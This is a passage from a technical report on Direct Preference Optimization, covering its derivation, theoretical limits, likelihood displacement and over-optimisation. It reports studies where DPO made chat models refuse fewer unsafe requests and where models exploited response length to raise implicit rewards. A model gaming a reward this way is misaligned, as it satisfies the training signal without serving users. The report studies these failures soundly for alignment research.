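Nobody knows π*, so DPO puts the policy in training, π, in its place and looks for the π that makes the observed choices most likely. This means minimising

$$L_{DPO}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

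The quantity β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is the *implicit reward*. Substituting it for r in the reward-model loss gives exactly the DPO loss. Lambert points out in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO does learn a reward model, which is the policy itself, though people often miss this.

In the three-response example from the start of the report, where the rewards were 1, 0 and −1 and β was 1, the implicit rewards of the optimal policy are 0.45, −0.55 and −1.55. Each is lower than the true reward by log Z, which is 0.55 here, so the differences between rewards are unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward function has an equivalent in log-ratio form that differs from it only by a constant for each prompt. The log-ratio form can therefore represent any preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry model.

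To compute the loss, the trainer adds up the log-probabilities of each response's tokens under the policy and under the reference model. The reference model never changes, so the trainer can run it over the dataset once and store the results. Only the policy then needs to be in memory during training, which Lambert says halves peak memory use. The policy generates no text during training. The theory assumes that the responses came from the reference model. When a public dataset came from another model, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the dataset's chosen responses and use it as the reference, which reduces the mismatch.

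### What the gradient does

Let m be the margin, the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The derivative of −log σ(m) is −σ(−m), and π_ref is a constant, so

$$\nabla L_{DPO} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sigma(-m)\,\bigl(\nabla\log\pi(y_w|x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_l|x)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

A step down this gradient pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected response's down. The weight σ(−m) is the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the wrong choice, so pairs that the policy orders wrongly have the most influence, and pairs that it orders correctly by a wide margin have almost none. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight.

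The table shows one preference pair, with β at 0.1, from the start of training, when the policy and the reference model are identical, until the policy has moved in the right direction. It also includes a policy that has moved equally far in the wrong direction.

| Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin | Predicted preference for chosen | Loss | Weight σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
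| +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.62 |

In the second row, the chosen response has become 7.4 times as likely as it was under the reference model, and the rejected one is one-twentieth as likely. The predicted preference is still only 62%, because β scales the gap of 5 between the log-ratios down to a margin of 0.5. To predict a 90% preference, the gap must reach 22. Since a log-ratio is a sum over tokens, small changes to each token can produce a gap this large. If both responses have 200 tokens, it is enough to raise each chosen token's log-probability by 0.055 and lower each rejected token's by the same amount. With β at 1, a gap of 2.2 would be enough, so a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model. The loss depends only on the gap, so log-ratios of −10 and −15 also give a loss of 0.47, even though both responses have become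 much less likely.

### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of at most 6 billion parameters. The results led many developers to try the method but are now mainly of historical interest.

In the most controlled task, GPT-2-large was trained to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied both the preference labels and the true reward. Over 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It outperformed even PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores. Because that version of PPO optimised the same objective with the true reward, its lower results show that the PPO runs stopped well short of the objective's optimum.

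For summaries of Reddit posts, the team started from a fine-tuned GPT-J with 6 billion parameters and used an existing set of human preferences. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's did so 57% of the time, each at its best sampling temperature. In a direct comparison, human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. When GPT-4 judged the same comparison, DPO's summaries won 54% of the time if the criteria were conciseness and coverage of the important points, and 47% if coverage was the only criterion. On news articles, without further training, the DPO model won 36% of comparisons with reference summaries and the PPO model won 26%.

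The dialogue task used Pythia-2.8B and 170,000 conversations from Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. DPO matched or beat the best of 128 samples from the fine-tuned model, and it was the only computationally efficient method whose answers GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's chosen responses. The team could not get the public PPO model they tried to outperform the base Pythia model, so they used best-of-128 sampling as a rough substitute for PPO.

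### Preferences that Bradley–Terry cannot fit

Rafailov and colleagues say that DPO optimises the same objective as the reward-model pipeline. The derivation supports this if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the network can represent the optimal policy, the comparisons determine the reward of every response the policy might produce, and training reaches the right minimum. Researchers have challenged each of these conditions.

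In the model of choice that Zeng and colleagues describe, a person perceives each response's true reward plus a random error and picks the response with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, the choice probabilities are exactly those given by the Bradley–Terry formula.

The independence assumption is doubtful when two responses are similar. Suppose raters compare two drafts that are identical except for one typing error. Any misjudgement of the content affects both drafts equally, so 95% of raters might pick the clean one. Bradley–Terry can fit this only with a reward gap of 2.9. Suppose also that an unrelated answer beats the flawed draft 60% of the time, a gap of 0.4. The model must then predict that the clean draft beats the unrelated answer 93% of the time (a gap of 2.5), although correcting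 one typing error would barely change the flawed draft's 40% win rate against that answer.

This is a serious objection to Bradley–Terry but a weak one to the equivalence, because the reward-model pipeline makes the same assumption. If an unrestricted policy minimises the DPO loss, its implicit reward minimises the reward-model loss on the same comparisons, however people choose. If the assumption is false, both methods produce the same wrong scores. The assumption is necessary for the stronger claim that the resulting policy is the best one for the people who made the comparisons. A separate reward model has the practical advantage that a team can test its scores on new comparisons before training a policy on them.

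### A network that cannot represent the optimal policy

The derivation treats the policy as a table with a free entry for every prompt and response. A real network has far fewer parameters than such a table has entries, so changing the probability of one response changes others too. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO then does. Let R be the set of implicit rewards that the network can express, r* the true reward, and n_ij the number of times that labelers compared responses i and j. With unlimited data, DPO finds

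$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r\in R}\;\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(P_{r^*}(i\succ j)\,\|\,P_{r}(i\succ j)\bigr)$$

This is the expressible reward whose predictions come closest to people's choices, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. If R contains the true reward, the two coincide and DPO reaches the same policy as the reward-model pipeline. Otherwise some predictions must be wrong, and which ones depends on the counts n_ij.

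Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single parameter θ, which it adds to A's logit and subtracts from B's, so any rise in A relative to C forces B down. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO matches their reward gap of 1 by setting βθ to 1, and B, the best response, loses probability. Gopalan and colleagues prove the result for large β, but in this example it holds for any β. With β at 1, the policies are:

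| Policy | A (reward 1) | B (reward 2) | C (reward 0) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between A and C | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| DPO, equal numbers of all three comparisons | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| Best policy for the KL-penalised objective | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 1.42 |

DPO can therefore leave the policy worse than it started, even with unlimited Bradley–Terry data, exact minimisation and full coverage by the reference policy. The reward-model pipeline avoids the problem here because it first trains a reward model to estimate how good each response is, and then separately finds the best θ for those estimates. DPO has to do both with the same parameter.

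A defender of DPO can reply that a one-parameter policy is an extreme case. A network with billions of parameters can adjust most responses far more independently, and the distortion shrinks as the set R grows. The comparison also assumes an accurate reward model, but real reward models are finite networks too and have their own errors. The general theory describes policies that stay close to the reference model, which requires a large β, so it may not apply to a long training run with a small β.

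Gopalan and colleagues also propose a repair, AuxDPO. It adds an adjustable correction to each response's implicit reward and penalises corrections that would change which policy is optimal. In the example, raising A and B equally would explain why both beat C, so θ could fit the preference for B over A. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro's multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. These gains fit the theory but don't confirm it, because AuxDPO's two extra variables for every training pair could also help by absorbing noisy labels.

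### Responses that nobody compared

The data may not determine a single policy, even when the model can represent any policy. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, prove that every policy the reward-model pipeline can produce also minimises the DPO loss, but that the loss has other minimisers the pipeline can never produce. They assume that PPO always finds the exact optimum.

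The first half holds because the DPO loss of a policy equals the reward-model loss of the policy's implicit reward. The DPO loss therefore can't go below the lowest reward-model loss. The optimal policy for a best-fitting reward model reaches that minimum, so it minimises the DPO loss.

The second half rests on a counterexample of the kind that Zeng and colleagues use to illustrate coverage. The reference probabilities of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.5 and zero, and the dataset contains one comparison, in which A beat B. If a and b are the trained policy's probabilities for A and B, the DPO loss is

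$$\log\bigl(1 + (b/a)^{\beta}\bigr)$$

The loss falls to zero whenever b is zero and a is not. A policy that always answers A achieves this, and so does one that answers A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time. The pipeline could never produce the second policy, because its optimum keeps the probability of C at zero.

This argument depends on a reference probability of exactly zero, which a language model almost never gives a response. Suppose instead that the reference probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, that β is 1 and that people prefer A to B 80% of the time. Any policy that makes A four times as likely as B now minimises the DPO loss, including one with probabilities of 0.64, 0.16 and 0.20 and one with 0.08, 0.02 and 0.90. The pipeline can also produce the second policy, because it is the exact optimum for a reward model that scores C 3.1 above A, and that score is consistent with the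 comparisons. When every reference probability is positive and the reward model can assign any score, the two methods have the same possible optima, so the second half of the theorem no longer holds.

The data still has a gap, because the comparisons fix the ratio of A's probability to B's but don't include C. C's probability therefore depends on how a network generalises. In the reward-modelling and PPO pipeline, the reward model scores C by its resemblance to responses that people judged. If C becomes more likely, PPO also samples it more often and applies the KL penalty to it. DPO never samples C, even though lowering B's probability must raise that of some other response, possibly C.

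A small experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests that this difference matters even when the reference probabilities are positive. They trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each, leaving many prompt-response pairs out of the data. DPO raised the probability of one missing response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some missing responses, but PPO kept their probabilities low and learned the optimal policy. PPO can sample every response many times in a problem this small, which is impossible with text, so the experiment illustrates the mechanism but is a weaker guide to the size of the effect.

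*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends results about pairs to the whole policy only when the comparisons for each prompt form a connected graph. Comparing response A with B and B with C fixes the ratios among all three, whereas comparing A with B and C with D leaves the ratios between the two pairs undetermined. A dataset with one pair per prompt fixes only one ratio per prompt, so the rest depend on how the model generalises.

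### Whether training reaches the right minimum

If 80% of people prefer one response to another, the DPO loss for that pair is lowest at a margin of 1.4. But most datasets have only one label per pair, so the observed preference is 100% and the loss keeps falling however large the margin grows. A variant called IPO uses a different loss that gives such pairs a finite target. With ordinary DPO, the result depends on the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and how much the pairs constrain one another through shared parameters. β sets the KL distance explicitly, as Lambert describes, only at the exact optimum, which a real run may stop short of or overshoot.

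A reward model trained on single labels also tends towards extreme scores. However, PPO measures the KL penalty on the policy's own responses throughout training, a safeguard that DPO lacks. But PPO doesn't reliably reach its optimum either, as its results on the film reviews showed. Equivalence between the two optima is therefore a weak guide to how actual training runs will compare.

Yang and colleagues make a more radical objection. Let δ be the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. For a true reward gap Δr, the closed-form optimum satisfies

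$$\delta^* = \delta_{ref} + \frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model makes the rejected response 20 times as likely as the chosen one, so that δ_ref is about −3. With a reward gap of 0.2 and β at 0.1, δ* is −1, and the optimal policy still makes the rejected response 2.7 times as likely. Yang and colleagues claim that DPO and the pipeline optimise the same objective if and only if the optimal policy never makes the rejected response more likely than the chosen one in the dataset. For Llama 3 8B Instruct with β at 0.1, they found that it did so in 45.5% of pairs.

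The "only if" part does not follow from their proof. To show that the methods diverge, they assume that the chosen response wins every time people compare the pair. Raising δ then always lowers the DPO loss, whether or not the pair meets the condition. If people choose according to Bradley–Terry, as Yang and colleagues assume elsewhere, the average loss is lowest at exactly δ*, whether δ* is positive or negative. An equation in their appendix gives DPO the same optimum. The condition is still useful because when it fails, the target that both methods share ranks the rejected response higher.

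The 45.5% figure also warrants caution because much of the spread in δ_ref, which had a standard deviation of 47 nats, probably comes from length. An extra hundred tokens make almost any response far less likely. The average of Δr/β was only 0.2, which implies a reward gap of 0.02 and, under Bradley–Terry, a preference of 50.5%. Preferences that close to chance are implausible, so the reward scores were probably on a different scale. A 75% preference would make Δr/β 11 nats, which is still small next to 47, so the share of such pairs would probably remain large.

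Yang and colleagues add that DPO's gradient shrinks before the policy favours the chosen response. How much it shrinks depends on the starting point, δ_ref. With β at 0.1 and δ_ref at −3, the gradient's weight falls only from 0.50 to 0.43 by the time the two responses are equally likely. With δ_ref at −47, it falls to 0.01, and the policy may well stall.

To test the effect of a bad reference model, the team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the dataset and then trained it on the remaining pairs. They compared DPO with their own variant, CPO, which requires a larger margin from each pair. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to everyday requests, DPO's length-adjusted win rates were 17%, 15% and 16%, and CPO's were 28%, 27% and 24%. DPO therefore performs badly when the reference model favours poor answers. The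 team did not run PPO from the same damaged models, so it is unknown whether the reward-model pipeline would perform better.

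## What goes wrong during DPO training

The DPO loss depends on the gap between two log-ratios, and training can widen that gap by lowering both. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses each start with a log-probability of −50, and training takes them to −55 and −70. The log-ratios are then −5 and −20. With β at 0.1, the margin is 1.5 and the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.20, even though the chosen response is now about 150 times less likely than it was.

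Since probabilities sum to one, other responses must have gained what these two lost. The amount is negligible, because e⁻⁵⁰ is about 2 × 10⁻²². But the same update also changes the probability of every response that resembles them. If the chosen response is a polite refusal, thousands of similar refusals may also have become less likely, and together they may have made up most of the model's answers.

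### Why the chosen response can lose probability

Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of log π(y_w|x) and log π(y_l|x) with respect to the model's parameters. A small DPO step on one pair moves the parameters in the direction g_w − g_l, so

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w|x) \propto \|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l|x) \propto g_w\cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2$$

Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. A small gradient-descent step on the DPO loss for this pair changes the chosen response's log-probability in proportion to ‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l, and the rejected response's in proportion to g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖². The first expression minus the second is ‖g_w − g_l‖², so the gap between the log-probabilities grows unless the two gradients are equal. But the chosen response still loses probability whenever g_w·g_l exceeds ‖g_w‖². This can happen when the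 policy is a neural network, but not when it is a table with a separate logit for every response.

A language model computes a token's logit by multiplying a hidden embedding, its internal representation of the text so far, by a fixed vector for that token. A simple model could have a hidden embedding that is a single number representing agreement, with token vectors of −1 for "No", −2 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". Training this model to prefer "No" to "Never" would move the embedding in the direction −1 − (−2) = +1, towards agreement.

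| Change in embedding | No (chosen) | Never (rejected) | Yes | DPO loss, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 41.4% | 7.6% | 51.0% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 9.8% | 0.7% | 89.5% | 0.13 |

The loss falls steadily while the model comes to give the opposite answer.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found the same pattern in real models and called the fall in the chosen response's probability *likelihood displacement*. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. After a round of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen tokens, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

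| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
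| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

Displacement is harmless when the probability lost by the chosen answer goes to another way of giving that answer, as it did when the pair was "Yes" and "No". When the two answers were tokens with similar meanings, the lost probability often went to tokens with the opposite meaning. Earlier work attributed displacement to limited model capacity, conflicts between training examples, or the supervised stage. None of these is necessary for displacement, since it occurred with one prompt and one-token answers, and in models that had skipped the supervised stage.

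For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the hidden embeddings. Let H_w be the sum of the embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and H_l the same sum for the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w\cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

This has the same form as the condition for the chosen response's probability to fall, with embeddings in place of gradients. To test the score, the team ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score, took groups of 512 from different points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. Chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Edit distance, which counts differences in wording, did not predict displacement.

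The raw score also depends on length. Over 99% of the inner products between embeddings were positive for Llama-3-8B on this dataset. If all the embeddings were the same unit vector, the score would be positive exactly when the rejected response was longer. Razin and colleagues therefore used a length-normalised version to filter data.

### Models that stopped refusing

In the most worrying result, DPO training meant to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests made them refuse fewer. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses per request from each model, used a judge model to label them as refusals or not, and marked refusals as chosen. When both responses had the same label, a small reward model chose between them. They then trained each model with DPO on its own pairs. On the training requests, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's from 74.4%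 to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on unseen requests.

Both models already refused most of the requests, so in over 70% of pairs both responses were refusals. As with the preference for "No" over "Never", lowering the probability of one refusal also lowered that of others, and compliance became more likely. Training only on pairs with two refusals reduced the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs with no refusals.

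Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest normalised scores prevented the fall and raised refusal rates above their starting point. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more made refusal rates drop again. The filter therefore discards at least 85% of the data, mostly pairs with matching labels. A developer who has such labels might get much of the benefit by dropping those pairs directly. This would be harder with general chat data, which has no simple equivalent of "refused" and "complied".

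Another remedy keeps all the pairs and adds a supervised term to the loss:

$$L = L_{DPO} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\pi(y_w|x)$$

In the opening example, the 5-nat fall in the chosen response's log-probability adds 5α to this loss, while the DPO part falls by 0.49. The total loss therefore rises if α is above about 0.1. In the refusal experiment, the added term prevented the drop, but filtering raised refusal rates more.

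DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024 with their Smaug models, applies a penalty only when the chosen response falls below its reference probability:

$$L_{DPOP} = -\,\mathbb{E}\log\sigma\!\left(m - \beta\lambda\max\!\left(0,\,\log\frac{\pi_{ref}(y_w|x)}{\pi(y_w|x)}\right)\right)$$

Here m is DPO's margin, the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. With λ at 5, the penalty turns the opening example's margin of 1.5 into 1.5 − 0.1 × 5 × 5 = −1, and the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.31 instead of falling to 0.20. With λ below 3, the loss would still fall because the penalty would be too small to outweigh the gain from lowering the rejected response's probability.

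Both remedies assume that a less likely chosen response is a bad sign. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, argue that some decline is normal. If the reference model has learned to reproduce the distribution of chosen responses, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w|x)} \approx -\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_{ref}\,\|\,\pi\bigr)$$

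Any move away from the reference model therefore lowers the average log-probability of chosen responses. In their experiments, as this average fell on held-out data, win rates first rose and then declined. By the same identity, the average DPO-Positive penalty on new chosen responses is at least λ times that divergence, so DPO-Positive also discourages changes that would improve the policy.

Researchers agree that displacement occurs. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven papers that report it and looks for penalties other than KL that would prevent it. Researchers disagree about what to do with the pairs that cause it. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs. Its method, MixDPO, keeps them in a training curriculum, and it outperformed DPO-Positive and DPO with a supervised term when all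 three were used to train Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also keeps such pairs, but uses them only to judge whether a small change to the model's parameters helps. The evidence for filtering is clearest where pairs of similar responses are common and the wrong answer is dangerous, as with refusals, but elsewhere filtering may discard useful information.

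### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but the original paper by Rafailov and colleagues left open whether a slight decline in performance in one experiment was over-optimisation.

A 2024 study found that overoptimisation does occur. The team trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, using the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses at seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL divergence from the reference model grew, win rates rose to a peak and then fell. Runs that moved far from the reference model usually did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model's win rate began to fall almost immediately, while the largest model's fell little or not at all with IPO.

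The formula Gao and colleagues had fitted to PPO also fitted these win rates, and a curve of the shape they had found for best-of-n fitted them about as well. The results therefore show that quality peaks and then falls, but not which of the two curves DPO follows.

A developer can't find the peak by watching the loss or the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs, because neither usefully predicted win rate among models of the same size. The reliable check is to generate answers throughout training and have people or a judge model compare them.

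One cause is that comparisons leave the probabilities of unseen responses undetermined, as the three-response counterexample showed. Rafailov and colleagues also trained a small network on an artificial problem with one preference pair. Under all three losses, both sequences in the pair lost probability, and a substantial share of the probability went to sequences outside the data.

A second cause affects prompts that the reference model already handles well. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) define the ideal policy as one that gives answers in proportion to human preferences. Suppose people choose A over B 80% of the time, and the reference model already answers in the same proportion. DPO still starts by predicting a 50–50 preference. With β at 1, fitting the preferences multiplies the model's 4 to 1 odds by 4, which raises A's share to 94%. Hu and colleagues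 prove, under mild assumptions, that losses of this type cannot move the policy closer to the ideal on weak prompts without moving it away on prompts where it was already ideal. The KL-penalised reward objective has the same optimum. Whether this is a fault depends on the goal, because someone who wants the better answer every time would welcome the change.

Chi-squared preference optimisation, which Huang, Zhan and colleagues proposed in 2024, changes the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Let z be a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. DPO's implicit reward is β log z. Adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty, which charges for the square of z − 1, changes the reward to

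$$\beta\,\phi(z), \qquad \phi(z) = z + \log z$$

The loss is otherwise the same as DPO's, but the full method also limits the size of the margin. Suppose β is 0.1, one response keeps its reference probability, and another should have a reward 1 higher. DPO would multiply the second response's odds relative to the first by about 22,000, whereas the new loss requires z to reach 8.8.

The claimed guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to constant factors,

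$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; c_R\,\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_x\sum_y\frac{\pi^*(y|x)^2}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}$$

Here J is expected reward, π̂ the trained policy, π* any policy chosen for comparison, n the number of preference pairs, and |Π| the number of policies the model can represent. The important term is C, which measures how well the reference model covers π* alone. If π* always gives an answer that the reference model gives 1% of the time, C is 100; at 25%, C is 4. DPO's error, by contrast, can depend on coverage of every policy training might reach, including bad ones.

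The guarantee assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, pairs sampled from the reference model, and a model that can represent the new objective's optimum. The factor c_R also grows exponentially with the reward range, so the bound may be too loose to be informative about a real training run. The method doesn't rule out displacement on a particular pair either. When z is far below 1, the logarithm dominates φ(z), so the opening example would still give a loss of about 0.20. The protection comes from having enough comparisons across the reference model's responses. Hu and colleagues' limitation also applies, because their proof covers any increasing function of z in place of the logarithm.

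### Longer answers

Over-optimisation is easiest to measure in response length. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on two human-labelled datasets that only slightly favoured longer responses. In Anthropic's dialogue data, chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In the Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. The trained models' answers were about twice as long as those in the data.

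The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on responses from the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of the reward's variance on the policy's own answers. Testing the reward on held-out pairs from the same dataset would therefore not reveal this correlation.

Park and colleagues subtract α for each token from the reward in the KL-penalised objective and repeat DPO's derivation, which gives

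$$L_{R\text{-}DPO} = -\,\mathbb{E}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l|x)} + \alpha|y_w| - \alpha|y_l|\right)$$

If α is 0.01 and the chosen response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the pair starts with a margin of 1. Its initial gradient weight is then 0.27 instead of 0.50, because length already accounts for part of the preference. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73.

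The penalty kept answers close to the length of the supervised model's, without a statistically significant change in overall win rates as judged by GPT-4. When models' answers had the same average length, the penalty raised win rates by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. Comparisons at equal length are more informative because GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. On dialogue, ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of a pass through the data, while the penalised model kept improving for two passes. The penalised model ended with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, with answers little more than half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence.

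The 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues, however, found that length does not cause most over-optimisation. With the same length penalty, win rates on Reddit summaries still peaked and fell, and the penalty may even have made the decline worse. Smaller models relied more on length, as did models that stayed closer to the reference model, so length may be the easiest pattern to learn from limited data.

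Other methods change how tokens count towards the loss. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports answers 10% to 40% shorter with better overall performance. SimPO, a variant of DPO, divides each response's log-probability by the response's length.

### How well the implicit reward generalises

A reward model and a DPO policy can start from the same network and train on the same pairs with the same loss, but they compute rewards differently. The reward model applies a small output layer to the hidden embedding of the whole response, while DPO's reward is a sum over the probabilities of individual tokens.

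Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared explicit reward models with DPO's implicit reward on Gemma and Mistral models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The two were about equally accurate on new pairs from the training dataset, where the explicit model won 52% of comparisons. On other datasets, the explicit model won over 90%. The implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average across five settings, and 7% lower in the worst.

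A DPO policy can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them, contrary to a popular explanation for why it makes a poor reward model. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a graph puzzle in which the model had to find a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit reward identified correct routes with 99.3% accuracy, against 98.0% for the explicit reward model, yet the policy could not produce a single correct route. This can happen because the implicit reward depends on relative changes in probability. With β at 0.1, a reward gap of 1 needs only a 22,000-fold change in relative probability, so a correct route's probability could rise from 10⁻³⁰ to 2 × 10⁻²⁶ and still be far too low for the model to write it in practice.

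Their own explanation is that implicit rewards depend too much on exact wording. They trained explicit and implicit reward models on four ways of agreeing with a statement, marked as chosen, and four ways of disagreeing, marked as rejected. On paraphrases of these responses, the explicit models were 100% accurate and the implicit ones about 2%. Guessing would give 50%, so the implicit models ranked the paraphrases the wrong way round. The mechanism is closely related to likelihood displacement, because raising the probability of one wording can lower that of another with the same meaning.

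The gap was smaller on ordinary data. After training on UltraFeedback, explicit reward models did better than implicit rewards on paraphrased and translated responses. Unlike in Lin and colleagues' tests, they also did better on new pairs from the same dataset. But implicit rewards did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. Their main weakness is therefore familiar content in new words.

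This matters most when the reward is used to label new responses. Lin and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with DPO, then trained it for two more rounds on newly labelled pairs. The model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval was 10.1% after the first stage. It rose to 13.9% when an explicit reward model labelled the new pairs, and to 11.1% when the policy's own implicit reward was used instead.

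## Preference losses that change DPO's assumptions

DPO assumes that human choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. It also needs responses in pairs and a reference model, usually from an earlier supervised stage. Most of the variants drop at least one of these. Several are easier to compare if h denotes the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's, which makes DPO's loss −log σ(βh).

### Preferences without Bradley–Terry

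When a pair has only one label, the preference looks unanimous, and DPO's loss keeps falling as h grows. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, trace this to the way Bradley–Terry turns preferences into rewards. If a share p of people prefer the first response, the reward gap is log(p/(1−p)). A rise from 99% to 99.7% therefore widens the gap about as much as a rise from 50% to 75%, and a unanimous preference makes it infinite. The optimal policy sets h to the reward gap divided by β, so when the gap is infinite, the policy never gives the losing response, whatever the value of β.

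People rarely all prefer the same response, but a small group of labellers will often agree. If 80% of people prefer one response and three people label the pair, all three will choose it 51% of the time. The reward-model pipeline has the same flaw in theory, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that in practice developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite, so the KL penalty still matters. Developers can't do this with DPO because it has no separate reward model.

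Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses the win rate itself as the reward:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\,P(y\succ y'\mid x)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref}\bigr)$$

Here μ is the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset. A win rate cannot exceed 1, so the penalty always counts for something. A derivation like DPO's leads to a squared loss on the same preference pairs:

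$$L_{IPO} = \mathbb{E}\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With β at 0.1, the target for h is 5, so training reduces a gap of 8. The table shows the probability of A at the minimum of the loss, where A and B are two responses that are equally likely under the reference model.

| β | DPO, 80% prefer A | DPO, all prefer A | IPO, 80% prefer A | IPO, all prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 100% | 95.3% | 99.3% |
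| 1 | 80.0% | 100% | 57.4% | 62.2% |
| 10 | 53.5% | 100% | 50.7% | 51.2% |

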